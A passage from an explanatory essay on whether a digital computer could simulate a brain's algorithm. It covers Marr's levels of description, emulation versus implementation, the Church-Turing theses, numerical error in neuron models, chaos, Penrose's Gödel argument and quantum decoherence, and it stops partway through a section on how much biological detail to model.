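# Simulating a Brain's Algorithm on an Ordinary Computer, and What Its Body and Surroundings Change

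## What it means to simulate a brain's algorithm

Brain simulation means modelling a nervous system's activity on a computer. Neuroscientists use it to test ideas about how neural circuits work. Some researchers hope to run a whole brain, perhaps a particular person's, as a program on ordinary computers, and some philosophers think such a program would have a mind. Current simulations are still far from this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models of the whole fruit-fly brain that reproduce known circuit activity, and feasibility runs that approach the human brain in scale but use heavily simplified neurons.

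In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle separates three questions that are often confused: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a computer can simulate what the brain does. Searle is among the best-known critics of the idea that computers can have minds, yet he thinks they can obviously simulate the brain in the sense in which they can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He flatly denies that the mind is a program. These views are consistent, so evidence that a brain can run on a computer does not by itself show that a mind can.

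### Algorithms and the machines that run them

An algorithm is a procedure that one can follow step by step without insight, such as the school method for adding long numbers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea precise with an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes discrete symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. Other logicians of the time proposed definitions that looked different but covered exactly the same functions, which is good evidence that the definitions all capture the informal idea.

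Turing also showed that one such machine can carry out the instructions of any other, if it is given a coded description of them. This machine is called a universal computer, and a laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. Even a universal computer cannot compute most functions, because there are far more functions than programs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*.

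Conventional hardware means general-purpose digital computers with clock-driven processors (CPUs and GPUs) and memory that holds both program and data. Digital computers handle discrete states, while analog computers work with continuously varying quantities.

### One calculator, three descriptions

David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. His example was a cash register, but a pocket calculator works as well.

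The top level describes what the device computes and why. The calculator adds, and addition has the same properties however we write the numbers. The order makes no difference, and adding zero changes nothing. The reason for using addition comes from the people who use the calculator. Shoppers expect an empty basket to cost nothing and the bill to be the same whichever item the cashier scans first. A few rules like these are enough to single out addition as the right operation.

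The middle level is the procedure, a way of representing numbers and a method for transforming them. One calculator may add decimal digits directly, carrying whenever a column passes nine, while another may convert the numbers to binary, add them, and convert the result back. The bottom level is the physical form. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the transistors of a cash register, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set, that ran a standard algorithm for noughts and crosses.

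*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) makes this scheme more exact. It treats each level as a coarse-graining of the one below, which means a redescription that groups together states whose differences do not matter for the purpose. Temperature, for example, groups together many arrangements of gas molecules. For the calculator, *P* stands for its physical states, *A* for the states of its procedure and *C* for its input-output behaviour. A map *g* from *P* to *A* sends each physical state to the procedural state it realises, so two slightly different voltages in a memory cell both count as a 1. A map *h* from *A* to *C* drops the procedure and keeps only the input-output behaviour, so the decimal and the binary calculator count as the same. The physical details therefore determine the procedure, and the procedure determines the function, but the reverse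 does not hold because both maps are many-to-one.

A sufficiently fine copy of a brain would reproduce its algorithm even if nobody knew what the algorithm was. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom assumed this in their 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation, written for the Future of Humanity Institute. In their view, engineers who had an inventory of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Inferring the algorithm from behaviour is much harder. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two successive algorithms for how the brain combines the views from two eyes, both based on the same theory of what the brain had to compute. Experiments on human perception showed that the first algorithm was not the brain's and that the second roughly was, because different algorithms fail in different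 ways when the input is poor.

The coarse-grained version does leave out part of Marr's account. Grouping a cash register's voltages can't explain why it should add, because the reason concerns shoppers. This omission can be ignored for a calculator, but not for an eye and a visual cortex, whose purpose depends on the world the animal has to see.

The phrase "a brain's algorithm" also assumes that the brain has one. Computers can model rivers and planetary systems, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, it does not follow that rivers compute. The phrase therefore covers two projects. One assumes that the brain follows a procedure and tries to run the same procedure elsewhere. The other treats the brain as a physical process and calculates its course, without assuming anything about what it might be computing. A model that solves equations for the voltages in neurons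 is the second kind, whatever its makers believe about minds.

### Simulation, emulation, implementation

From here on, a simulation means a running computer model whose states represent the states of another system. The numbers in a weather model represent pressures and wind speeds, while those in a brain model represent the voltages of neurons or the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons. This definition does not specify how much of the other system's inner workings the model shares.

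An emulation shares the brain's algorithm, at some stated level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a nearly mathematical definition. A brain has a state *x*, which changes under input *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output at each moment depends on its state. A model has its own state *X* and rule *F*. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It also emulates the brain if *F* is the same rule as *f* when the two sets of states are matched one to one. Applied strictly, the definition excludes every chaotic system, because small differences at the start grow until the outputs diverge, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise.

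Whether a simulation succeeds depends on the level of description it is meant to copy. Software that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory did with bits, and it can run the old programs without simulating the currents in the chips.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained further on one person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. More training on the same pages would not fix this, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

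They use "simulation" more narrowly than this report does, for models that match a system's outputs without necessarily sharing the causes, and they contrast it with emulation. In the wider sense used here, an emulation is a demanding kind of simulation, and the diary model is at best a simulation of somebody's prose. They also judge a model's accuracy separately from whether it counts as an emulation. A model can meet all their criteria for a minimal emulation, which include wiring, cell types and plasticity, and still make poor predictions about the animal it models.

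Implementation is a relation between a physical system and a computation, and it doesn't require a target system. According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This requires a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's formal states. Whenever the computation would go from state *S* with input *I* to state *S'*, being in the physical state that matches *S* and receiving the input that matches *I* must reliably cause the system to enter the state that matches *S'*.

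The phrase "reliably causes" rules out systems that match a computation only on one occasion. For example, a rock warming in the morning sun passes through four successive temperatures, which we could label 0, 1, 0, 1. This sequence matches a program that flips a digit back and forth. But if the rock starts at the first temperature in the evening, it may well cool instead, so it does not implement the program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) explicitly requires the match to hold across the whole range of inputs for which the computation is defined, so a match found in one recorded run does not count.

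Searle once remarked that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern among its molecules must match the program's structure. Chalmers replies that a wall has essentially no chance of implementing a complex computation. One with 1,000 components, each of which can take ten values, has 10^1000 possible states, and each state must reliably lead to the correct next one. Searle accepts that a tighter definition could probably rule out the wall, but his main objection is that physical states count as computational only under somebody's interpretation. Kanai and Ma try to answer this objection by requiring, beyond implementation, that the states in the mapping be distinctions that make a causal difference within the system itself.

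A weather-forecasting computer implements a forecasting program and simulates a storm. It does not implement the storm, because a storm is not a computation. When the target is a brain, people disagree about what corresponds to the storm.

### Roles and materials

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, a heart is defined by its role of pumping blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that these roles are computational, so that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. This places the mind at Marr's middle level, the procedure, although Marr used the word "computational" for the top level. A functionalist can reject the narrower view, for instance by holding that the role of pain includes triggering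 the release of hormones and that no data processing fills that role.

Chalmers defends the computational version by contrasting mentality with digestion. A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but a computer that implemented the same computation would not digest anything. Chalmers argues that mentality, unlike digestion, is an "organizational invariant", a property that a system keeps as long as it keeps its pattern of causal organisation. Searle denies this in his simulation argument and claims that mentality is like digestion.

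Multiple realisability is the possibility that different physical mechanisms carry out the same function. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that the material makes no difference to the mind so long as the organisation is kept. People often infer the second from the first, but the inference is invalid. Searle gives the example of a carburettor, which can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons. If two materials both work, neither is indispensable, but they may still share a property that the function requires.

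If octopuses and people both feel pain, then pain is multiply realisable, because their brains are built very differently. But both brains use living neurons that signal with chemicals, so comparing them gives no evidence about whether silicon could also produce pain.

Chandaria and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the material could matter. First, it may be that only certain mechanisms can achieve the organisation, in which case substrate independence is true in principle but of no practical use to an engineer. Second, the mechanism may itself be part of what consciousness consists in, in which case a perfect copy of the organisation in another material would still lack consciousness. Only the second possibility directly contradicts substrate independence. Marr gives a mild example of a practical limit. A nerve cell has thousands of connections while a logic gate has a few, so some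 procedures suit brains much better than chips.

### Embedding

So far we have treated the brain as an object with a clear boundary, like the calculator. But real brains are coupled to many things outside them. We call this coupling "embedding", and it has physical, cultural and social parts.

The physical part is the body and its surroundings. When a person walks around a tomato, its visible outline changes with every step, and reaching for it lets them feel its weight and texture. In this way, the brain's output keeps changing its next input. Some theorists in the tradition that Chandaria and colleagues call 4E (embodied, embedded, enactive and extended) hold that seeing the tomato consists in this whole loop, not in a picture inside the head.

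The child's carrying procedure depends on culture, because it uses a notation that other people invented and somebody had to teach. Marr observes that adding and multiplying are easy with Arabic numerals but that multiplying with Roman numerals is very hard. The procedure also depends on paper, which holds the digits that the child would otherwise forget. It is not obvious whether the algorithm runs in the child's brain alone or in the brain, hand and paper together.

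The social part is real-time interaction with other people, in which Chandaria and colleagues include joint action and mutual attention. They list developmental history separately, meaning the years over which an organism and its interactions with the world have shaped each other.

### Three conditions, and the question of what to copy

To claim that conventional hardware could run a mind is to make three claims at once, and each can fail while the others hold. Chandaria and colleagues separate them as follows:

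- **Computability.** A digital computer can, in principle, calculate the brain's relevant dynamics. The usual ground for this is the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any accuracy.
- **Affordability.** Some machine that people could really build can do the calculation. Sandberg and Bostrom are explicit that computability does not establish this.
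- **Preservation.** The simulation keeps whatever the mind depends on.

Stronger claims about what a copy preserves require stronger assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom think a copy could do a person's job and fool that person's friends even if no strong metaphysical assumption is true. Their case for the copy having experiences also assumes multiple realisability.

Embedding complicates all three in the same way, because each treats the boundary of "the brain's dynamics" as settled. The rule *f*(*I*, *x*) describes how a brain responds to input but does not include the source of that input. In life, *I* comes from a body and a world that the brain has just acted on.

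The choice of boundary determines whether the process that must be computable is the brain's response alone or its whole exchange with the body and surroundings, including muscles, hormones and weather. A wider boundary also requires more computation, because a body and a world must be simulated too, though perhaps in much less detail than the neurons. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap assumes that accurate behaviour requires only the brain and some parts of the body, but it still lists a body simulator and a simulated environment among the things to build. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether the scope should be the brain or the entire body.

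The boundary between a mind and its surroundings matters most when the goal is to preserve that mind. If a mind depends only on what happens inside the skull, the simulation needs a body and world only to supply suitable input, and any source of that input will do. If it depends partly on the loop through body, tools and other people, even a perfect copy of the brain's tissue leaves out part of the system that had the mind. Kanai and Ma, who defend the possibility of conscious simulations, therefore include the boundary between agent, body and world in what a simulation has to reproduce.

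## Checking whether a digital computer can compute what a brain does

A brain's course is computable if some program, given unlimited time and memory, could follow it as closely as we like. If no such program exists, the process is uncomputable. If one does exist, the work can still grow exponentially, multiplying with every part added to the system, so that doubling the system's size squares the work. People often confuse these two problems. Quantum physics, for instance, often appears in arguments that the brain is uncomputable, but it supports at most the claim that the work grows exponentially.

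### Three theses that share a name

The usual argument that a digital computer can compute what a brain does appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, which dates to papers that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936. In its original, mathematical form, the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person can calculate with pencil and paper by following a finite list of clear instructions. Copeland and Shagrir stress in *Physical Computability Theses* that Church and Turing had this human activity in mind, at a time when "computer" was a job title. Copeland writes in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that Turing never claimed that his machines can do everything that any machine can do.

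The physical Church-Turing thesis is a claim about nature, with a modest and a bold version. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes. The bold version, which Copeland and Shagrir restrict to finite physical systems, is the conjecture behind the computability condition in the previous section. It covers rivers and stomachs as well as brains, whether or not any of them computes anything.

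Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, shows how often people draw conclusions about brains from the mathematical Church–Turing thesis. The Church–Turing fallacy, a name he credits to Jack Copeland, is the inference that because the brain is a mechanism, the work of Church and Turing guarantees that a Turing machine can reproduce its capacities. The mathematical thesis does not guarantee this, because it applies only to functions that we already know somebody could calculate by rule. One of his examples of the fallacy is a remark by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland that a digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. The halting function is a counterexample. Its value is 1 if a given program eventually stops on a given input and 0 if it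 runs forever. This rule is definite, but Turing proved that no program computes the function.

Searle thinks it follows trivially from Church's thesis that computers can simulate brains, since a computer can simulate anything that we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But this assumes that the brain can be described that way, which is the question we are trying to answer.

If the brain is a finite physical system, and a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy, then a Turing machine can simulate the brain. This argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the second premise, which is the bold thesis. The modest thesis can't replace it. Piccinini points out that the modest thesis applies to brains only if we already know that they compute, and that even then it implies only that they are not hypercomputers, meaning machines that compute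 functions no Turing machine can compute.

So how good is the bold thesis? Piccinini thinks that its strict versions are false and that looser versions, which ask only for approximation, depend on the system and on how close an approximation we demand. Copeland and Shagrir regard their version as an open empirical hypothesis, against which there is no decisive evidence so far if the universe is deterministic. Piccinini also complains that a thesis covering every physical system would make it trivial to call the brain computational. This is a fair complaint against someone who wants to explain minds by computation, but it needn't worry an engineer. If the thesis covers stomachs and weather too, then adding a body and surroundings to the simulation raises the cost without changing the answer in principle. (A textbook Turing machine receives all its input at the start, whereas a brain's input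 keeps arriving in response to what the brain does, and theorists of interactive computation think this difference matters.)

Arguing that a digital computer can compute what a brain does doesn't seem to require a claim about all of physics. The processes that neuroscientists know to drive neurons, such as currents through membranes and the diffusion of chemicals, follow equations that numerical methods can approximate. This doesn't prove that nothing else matters, but it means a critic should name something in the brain that these methods can't approximate.

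### Continuous voltages and discrete time steps

The most obvious possible obstacle is that a neuron's voltage varies smoothly, while a digital computer stores rounded numbers and updates them in discrete time steps. We can calculate how much error this causes in a simple case.

A standard model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the cell membrane as a capacitor that stores charge, in parallel with a resistor through which charge leaks away. The derivation in Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, part of an online textbook, splits the input current *I* between the two and arrives at

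τ d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *RI*

where *u* is the voltage, *u*_rest its resting value, *R* the leak resistance and τ the membrane time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage settles. When *u* reaches a threshold, the model records a spike (the brief electrical pulse by which neurons signal) and resets the voltage. The model leaves out the shape of the spike, on the ground that a given neuron's spikes all look much alike.

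A neuron starts at rest with a time constant of 20 ms, a steady drive *RI* of 20 mV, and a threshold 15 mV above rest. The exact solution for its voltage above rest is *V*(*t*) = 20(1 − e^(−*t*/20)). The neuron fires when *V* = 15, so e^(−*t*/20) = 1/4 and *t* = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms.

A computer can approximate the same answer by Euler's method, the crudest in common use. At each step the program works out how fast the voltage is rising, assumes that this rate holds for the whole step, and adds the resulting change to the voltage. With steps of 5 ms, the voltage goes 0, 5, 8.75, 11.56, 13.67, 15.25, and the model fires at 25 ms. Shorter steps are much more accurate. In the last column of the table, the neuron resets to rest after each firing and fires 32 times, which takes 887 ms in the exact solution.

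| Step | First spike | Error in first spike | Error in 32nd spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 25 ms | 2.7 ms early | 87 ms early |
| 1 ms | 28 ms | 0.27 ms late | 8.8 ms late |
| 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | 0.03 ms early | 0.8 ms early |

The 1 ms result is partly luck, because two errors partly cancel. Euler's method makes the voltage climb too fast, because the true rate of rise falls during each step, but the program can register a spike only at the end of a step, which delays it. After 27 steps the computed voltage is 14.993 mV, just below threshold, so the program doesn't register the spike until the 28th.

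Whether these errors are large depends on how precisely a real neuron repeats its response to the same input. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex, after blocking the input from other cells with drugs. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, small irregularities added up, and the standard deviation of spike timing across trials grew from 0.62 ms at the first spike to 31 ms at the last. When the current fluctuated, as a neuron's input does in a living brain, most responses repeated to within 1 or 2 ms throughout the trial, and the best to under 1 ms.

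Compared with these figures, a 5 ms step is too coarse, and a 1 ms step is barely tolerable for this neuron. At 0.1 ms, the error in the first spike's timing is less than a twentieth of the real cell's variability. Timing in a working brain probably varies more than this comparison suggests, because the slice experiment deliberately excluded the unreliability of synapses. *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex* includes a recording from a neuron in a living animal's brain that fired at 14.82 ± 1.93 ms over ten repeats of one tone.

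A numerical error smaller than the noise can still matter, because it can push every neuron in a network the same way, whereas noise differs from cell to cell. A coarse time grid also makes neurons fire at exactly the same instant when in reality they would have fired slightly apart. A digital computer can correct both problems by taking shorter steps or using a better method. For this particular equation, a program can evaluate 20 ln 4 directly to sixteen digits.

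Turing (1950) had already considered the objection from continuity. He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one. For example, the model neuron fires after about 100 ms with a drive of 15.1 mV but never fires with a drive of 14.9 mV.

He replied that nobody questioning the two systems from outside could exploit the difference. He compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, an analogue machine for solving equations. Asked for the value of π, the analyser gives a slightly inexact answer that the digital computer can't predict. But the computer can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the machines apart.

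Matching the spread of the answers is enough for Turing's purpose, which was to ask whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. It is less useful for emulation, because a program can do this without matching the process that produced the answers. The numerical argument partly fills that gap, since its program tracks the voltage itself. Neither argument addresses the claim by the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru that continuous dynamics matter to consciousness, because that claim is about what a simulation must preserve.

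A purely mathematical worry remains. Almost all real numbers, like most functions, are uncomputable, because they outnumber the programs that could print their digits. If a neuron's voltage passes from one such number to another, it has, strictly speaking, done something no computer can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts this against the boldest forms of the physical thesis. Copeland and Shagrir answer with a definition of computability suited to continuous quantities. Roughly, a function is computable if a program can approximate its output as accurately as we like, given a sufficiently accurate approximation of the input, and can also work out how accurate that input must be. Addition meets this definition even for numbers whose digits no program could print. This is surely the relevant definition if the aim is to simulate a brain to within some tolerance.

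### Hypercomputers and hidden digits

A more ambitious objection is that the brain may be a hypercomputer. Theorists have designed several such machines on paper. In one design, which Copeland and Shagrir describe, an observer starts a program on a computer and then travels through curved spacetime, perhaps near a huge rotating black hole, along a path on which the computer's endless future fits into an hour of the observer's time. The computer sends a signal if the program ever stops, so by the end of the hour the observer knows whether it stops, which is a value of the halting function. Physicists dispute whether anyone could build this. The dispute hardly matters for brains because, as Piccinini remarks, there is little reason to think that something so small has access to exotic spacetimes.

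Hava Siegelmann's analog recurrent neural networks look more relevant, since they at least resemble brains. Ordinary artificial networks compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that, among networks with current or foreseeable practical uses, a recurrent network (one whose signals feed back into it) is equivalent to a finite-state machine if it has finitely many units, and to a Turing machine if it can keep adding them. Siegelmann, however, allowed the strength of a connection to be any real number, held exactly. A real number has infinitely many digits, which can list the values of the halting function for every program in turn. A network with this number as a connection strength can extract the digits one after another, and so "compute" what no Turing machine can.

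All the extra power comes from that one number. To set the connection's strength deliberately, somebody would have to know infinitely many correct digits, which would already require a hypercomputer. Even if nature had set the strength by chance, noise would prevent the network from reading all the digits. If a connection's strength can vary over a range of 1 and jitters by about a thousandth, only its first three decimal digits carry information.

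In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998), Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that a finite analog network with realistic noise in its units can reliably recognise only the patterns that a finite-state machine can, so it is less powerful than a Turing machine. In 1999, Maass and Eduardo Sontag showed that under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, such a network can't recognise even all of those patterns. The theorems cover only networks of fixed size that give reliably correct answers, so they don't describe everything a brain does. But they come close to refuting the objection that a brain's analog computation is beyond a digital computer, because brains are noisy at every scale anyone has measured.

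In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards took a different route with the wave equation, which describes how sound or a ripple spreads. They constructed a starting condition that a program can compute, but for which the equation's unique solution is not computable. So even if we know a physical law and can compute the starting state as accurately as we like, there may be no program that can compute the result.

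According to Copeland and Shagrir, the philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky replied to Pour-El and Richards's result about waves that the starting condition is so intricate that it can hardly be expected to arise naturally, and that physics is never accurate beyond a few decimal digits. Copeland and Shagrir think the result still matters in principle because it shows that physical processes need not preserve computability. A more specific reply applies to brains. Voltage spreads along a nerve fibre largely by diffusion, which smooths out fine detail, and Pour-El and Richards themselves proved in their 1989 book *Computability in Analysis and Physics* that the equation for heat diffusion preserves computability. To use their result against brain simulation, someone would have to find a wave in the brain that starts from an infinitely intricate shape and whose finest details affect behaviour.

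### Chaos and chance

Chaos, which already made the strict definition of emulation unworkable, is a more serious practical obstacle than either of these because it doesn't depend on infinite precision. Piccinini concludes that a simulation can approximate a chaotic system only for a relatively short time before diverging from it.

Copeland and Shagrir discuss an idealised system, a particle bouncing between mirrors, in which any error doubles with every round. To predict the particle's position after *k* rounds to within 1/2, one has to know its starting position to within 2^−(*k*+1), which requires one more binary digit per round. A prediction a thousand rounds ahead needs about 300 decimal digits, which a laptop handles easily. But no instrument could measure the starting position to 300 digits, and any real particle would meet disturbances far larger than the last of those digits. Chaos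 therefore rules out reproducing one particular brain's exact future, but it doesn't support the claim that brains are uncomputable or, by itself, the claim that simulating them takes exponential computing resources.

A simulated brain might depart from the original within seconds and still react as the original might have done, with the same habits and the same spread of moods. Whether the departure matters depends on what we want from the simulation. Similarly, a forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next year but can say how often it rains there in May. Sandberg and Bostrom's noise-level standard for emulation relies on this distinction. The original brain would also have followed a different course if a few ion channels had opened at other moments, and we wouldn't say that this made it a different person.

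I don't think this reply is proven, though. A chaotic model can have small errors at each step and still get the long-run statistics wrong, because errors in the same direction can shift its whole range of behaviour. For example, a model whose inhibitory neurons are all slightly too weak might drift into seizures. Researchers therefore have to check the range of behaviour separately from the accuracy of each step.

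Randomness raises a similar issue. Suppose we watch a radioactive sample and write 1 for each interval in which an atom decays and 0 for each interval in which none does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if quantum events are truly random and the record never ends, then with probability one no program could generate it, because there are more possible records than programs. Strictly speaking, one such process is enough to refute the boldest forms of the physical thesis. Copeland argues that a digital computer with a random element attached is also a counterexample to the modest thesis, but Shagrir denies that such a machine computes the sequence it produces.

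Little of this affects a brain simulation. A random process doesn't solve a specified problem, and the simulation has to reproduce only the probabilities of random events, not the particular events that occurred in one brain. Programmers routinely do this with pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic program generates and which pass statistical tests for randomness. In the documentation for the neuron simulator Brian 2, a short *Example* on the reliability of spike timing gives 25 copies of a neuron with a 20 ms time constant the same steady current and adds random noise to each. If someone wants true randomness, a computer can get it from a physical noise source.

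Even a perfect simulation would leave some questions that no general method can answer. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish simulating a system from deciding questions about its unlimited future, such as whether a planetary system will stay stable forever. A Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, but no program can decide in every case whether the other will halt. Similarly, a computer might simulate a person perfectly, yet there might be no general way to find out whether that person would ever say a particular sentence except to run the simulation and wait. The strict result requires unlimited memory, which no brain has, but a brain has so many possible states that this limit makes little practical difference.

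### Penrose's argument from Gödel

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that mathematicians do something that no program can do. If he is right, and if they do it with their brains, then the brain is a counterexample to the bold thesis.

The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers undecided, and for a suitable system we can construct a true statement that it can't prove. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose supposes that some procedure *A* captures every method by which human mathematicians can establish that a program never halts, and that *A* is sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict. Given a program and an input, *A* halts only if it has established that the program never halts on that input.

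1. Number all the programs that take a single number as input. Let *A*(*n*, *n*) be the procedure applied to program *n* running on input *n*.
2. *A*(*n*, *n*) is itself a computation that depends on one number, so it appears somewhere in the list, say as program *k*.
3. Program *k* running on input *k* is therefore the same computation as *A*(*k*, *k*).
4. If *A*(*k*, *k*) halted, it would have established that program *k* never halts on input *k*. But that is the same computation, so *A* would be wrong.
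5. Since *A* is sound, *A*(*k*, *k*) never halts. We have just seen that this is so, and *A* can't establish it.

So *A* did not capture all our methods, and Penrose infers that human mathematical understanding does not consist of running any algorithm that we could know to be sound.

Steps 1 to 4 are good mathematics, but the argument's weak point is its assumption that *A* is sound. We can see that *A*(*k*, *k*) never halts only if we know that *A* makes no mistakes, and we don't know that about whatever procedure our brains follow. Turing made the essential reply to an earlier form of the argument. The theorem proves that every particular machine has limits, but people have only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He granted that we feel a certain superiority when we catch a machine in an error, but thought we shouldn't make too much of it, because we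 often give wrong answers ourselves. Besides, if we can outwit one machine, another machine may be able to outwit it too.

The argument also doesn't apply to brain simulation for another reason. A brain simulation calculates voltages rather than listing theorems, and it eventually produces the simulated mathematician's verdicts, including mistaken ones. The simulated mathematician could also read *Shadows of the Mind* and find it convincing. Even if we had the complete program for a mathematician's brain, we could hardly survey billions of simulated cells and certify that the person would never assert a falsehood, and step 5 fails without that certification.

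Penrose has answered many critics, and Copeland and Shagrir call his conjecture highly controversial without calling it refuted. I think the argument's dependence on known soundness is a gap that nobody has closed. The conjecture would still deserve attention if there were independent evidence of uncomputable physics in neurons, which is why Penrose turned to quantum mechanics.

### Quantum effects, and what they would cost

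A quantum computer manipulates qubits, which can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't fully describe the state of the whole. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than any known method on an ordinary machine, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it computes only functions that a Turing machine can also compute. Tien Kieu proposed a quantum device to solve a class of equations that no Turing machine can decide, but it would need infinite precision, which also rules out Siegelmann's networks as physical machines.

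So if the brain turned out to be a standard quantum computer, a digital computer could still compute what it does, but the simulation could require far more memory and time. The most direct way to simulate *n* entangled qubits on a digital computer is to store a number for each of their 2^*n* joint states. For 300 qubits, this is about 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

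*Fundamental Physics and Computation* states the extended Church-Turing thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physically reasonable computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. This means the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. It attributes to the physicist Richard Feynman the contrary thesis that some quantum device can't be simulated this efficiently. A person can accept both Feynman's thesis and the bold physical thesis.

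If Siegelmann's networks, the wave equation or the argument from Gödel applied to brains, brains would be uncomputable. Large-scale quantum entanglement in neurons would mean only that conventional hardware might need exponential resources to simulate them. Getting from quantum physics to uncomputability requires an extra assumption, and Penrose supplies it by proposing that superpositions collapse through an undiscovered, gravity-related process that no program can reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, the protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry traffic inside them.

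Quantum effects could make a brain's computation very hard or impossible for a digital computer to reproduce, but only if quantum superpositions in the brain last long enough to affect neurons. Interactions with surrounding particles destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long superpositions would survive in warm, wet brain tissue. His estimates ranged from 10^−20 seconds for the ions that cross a firing neuron's membrane to 10^−13 seconds for excitations in microtubules. Neural events take between 10^−3 and 10^−1 seconds, so by these estimates even the longest-lived superposition would last only one ten-billionth as long as the fastest neural events.

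Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had tested a model that nobody held. After adjusting his formula to fit their proposal, they obtained a decoherence time of 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. That closes most of the gap but is still at least ten times too short. To close the rest, they appealed to protective effects such as layers of ordered water around the microtubules. These effects might exist, but an estimate that changes by eight or nine powers of ten when its assumptions change is not much evidence for either side, and measurements would be better.

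Experimenters have begun to supply evidence relevant to the theory that the brain relies on quantum effects in microtubules. Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that microtubules in solution fluoresce more efficiently than the separate protein units that make them up, which fits a prediction that molecules in the tube emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect. In the same year, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Defenders of the quantum theory had predicted such a delay. But microtubules also have many ordinary functions in neurons, so a drug that changes them could alter the response to an anaesthetic without involving quantum effects. The fluorescence result is better evidence of a quantum effect, but it comes from purified protein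 and doesn't show that the effect influences when a neuron fires. To cast doubt on simulation with conventional hardware, an experiment would have to find entanglement that spans many molecules, lasts about a millisecond, and changes which neurons fire.

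## Choosing how much biological detail to keep

Even if a digital computer can simulate anything that happens in a brain, someone has to decide what to include. Brains contain voltages, ion concentrations, drifting peptides and genes that switch on and off, and nobody has simulated all of them at once. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the choice strictly empirical and list it among the field's unresolved problems. The evidence so far comes mostly from flies, worms and models of single cells, and some of it supports keeping more detail while some supports keeping less.

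### From firing rates to molecules

The coarsest models have no individual neurons. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes models in which one equation represents the collective activity of hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. An ordinary desktop computer can solve these models.

A firing-rate unit is finer, usually representing one neuron or a small group. Its state is a single number, the average number of spikes per second, which depends on a weighted sum of the rates of the units that feed it. This discards the timing of individual spikes. The model represents two neurons that each fire 20 times a second in the same way whether or not they fire together, although a third neuron that receives input from both may respond only when they do.

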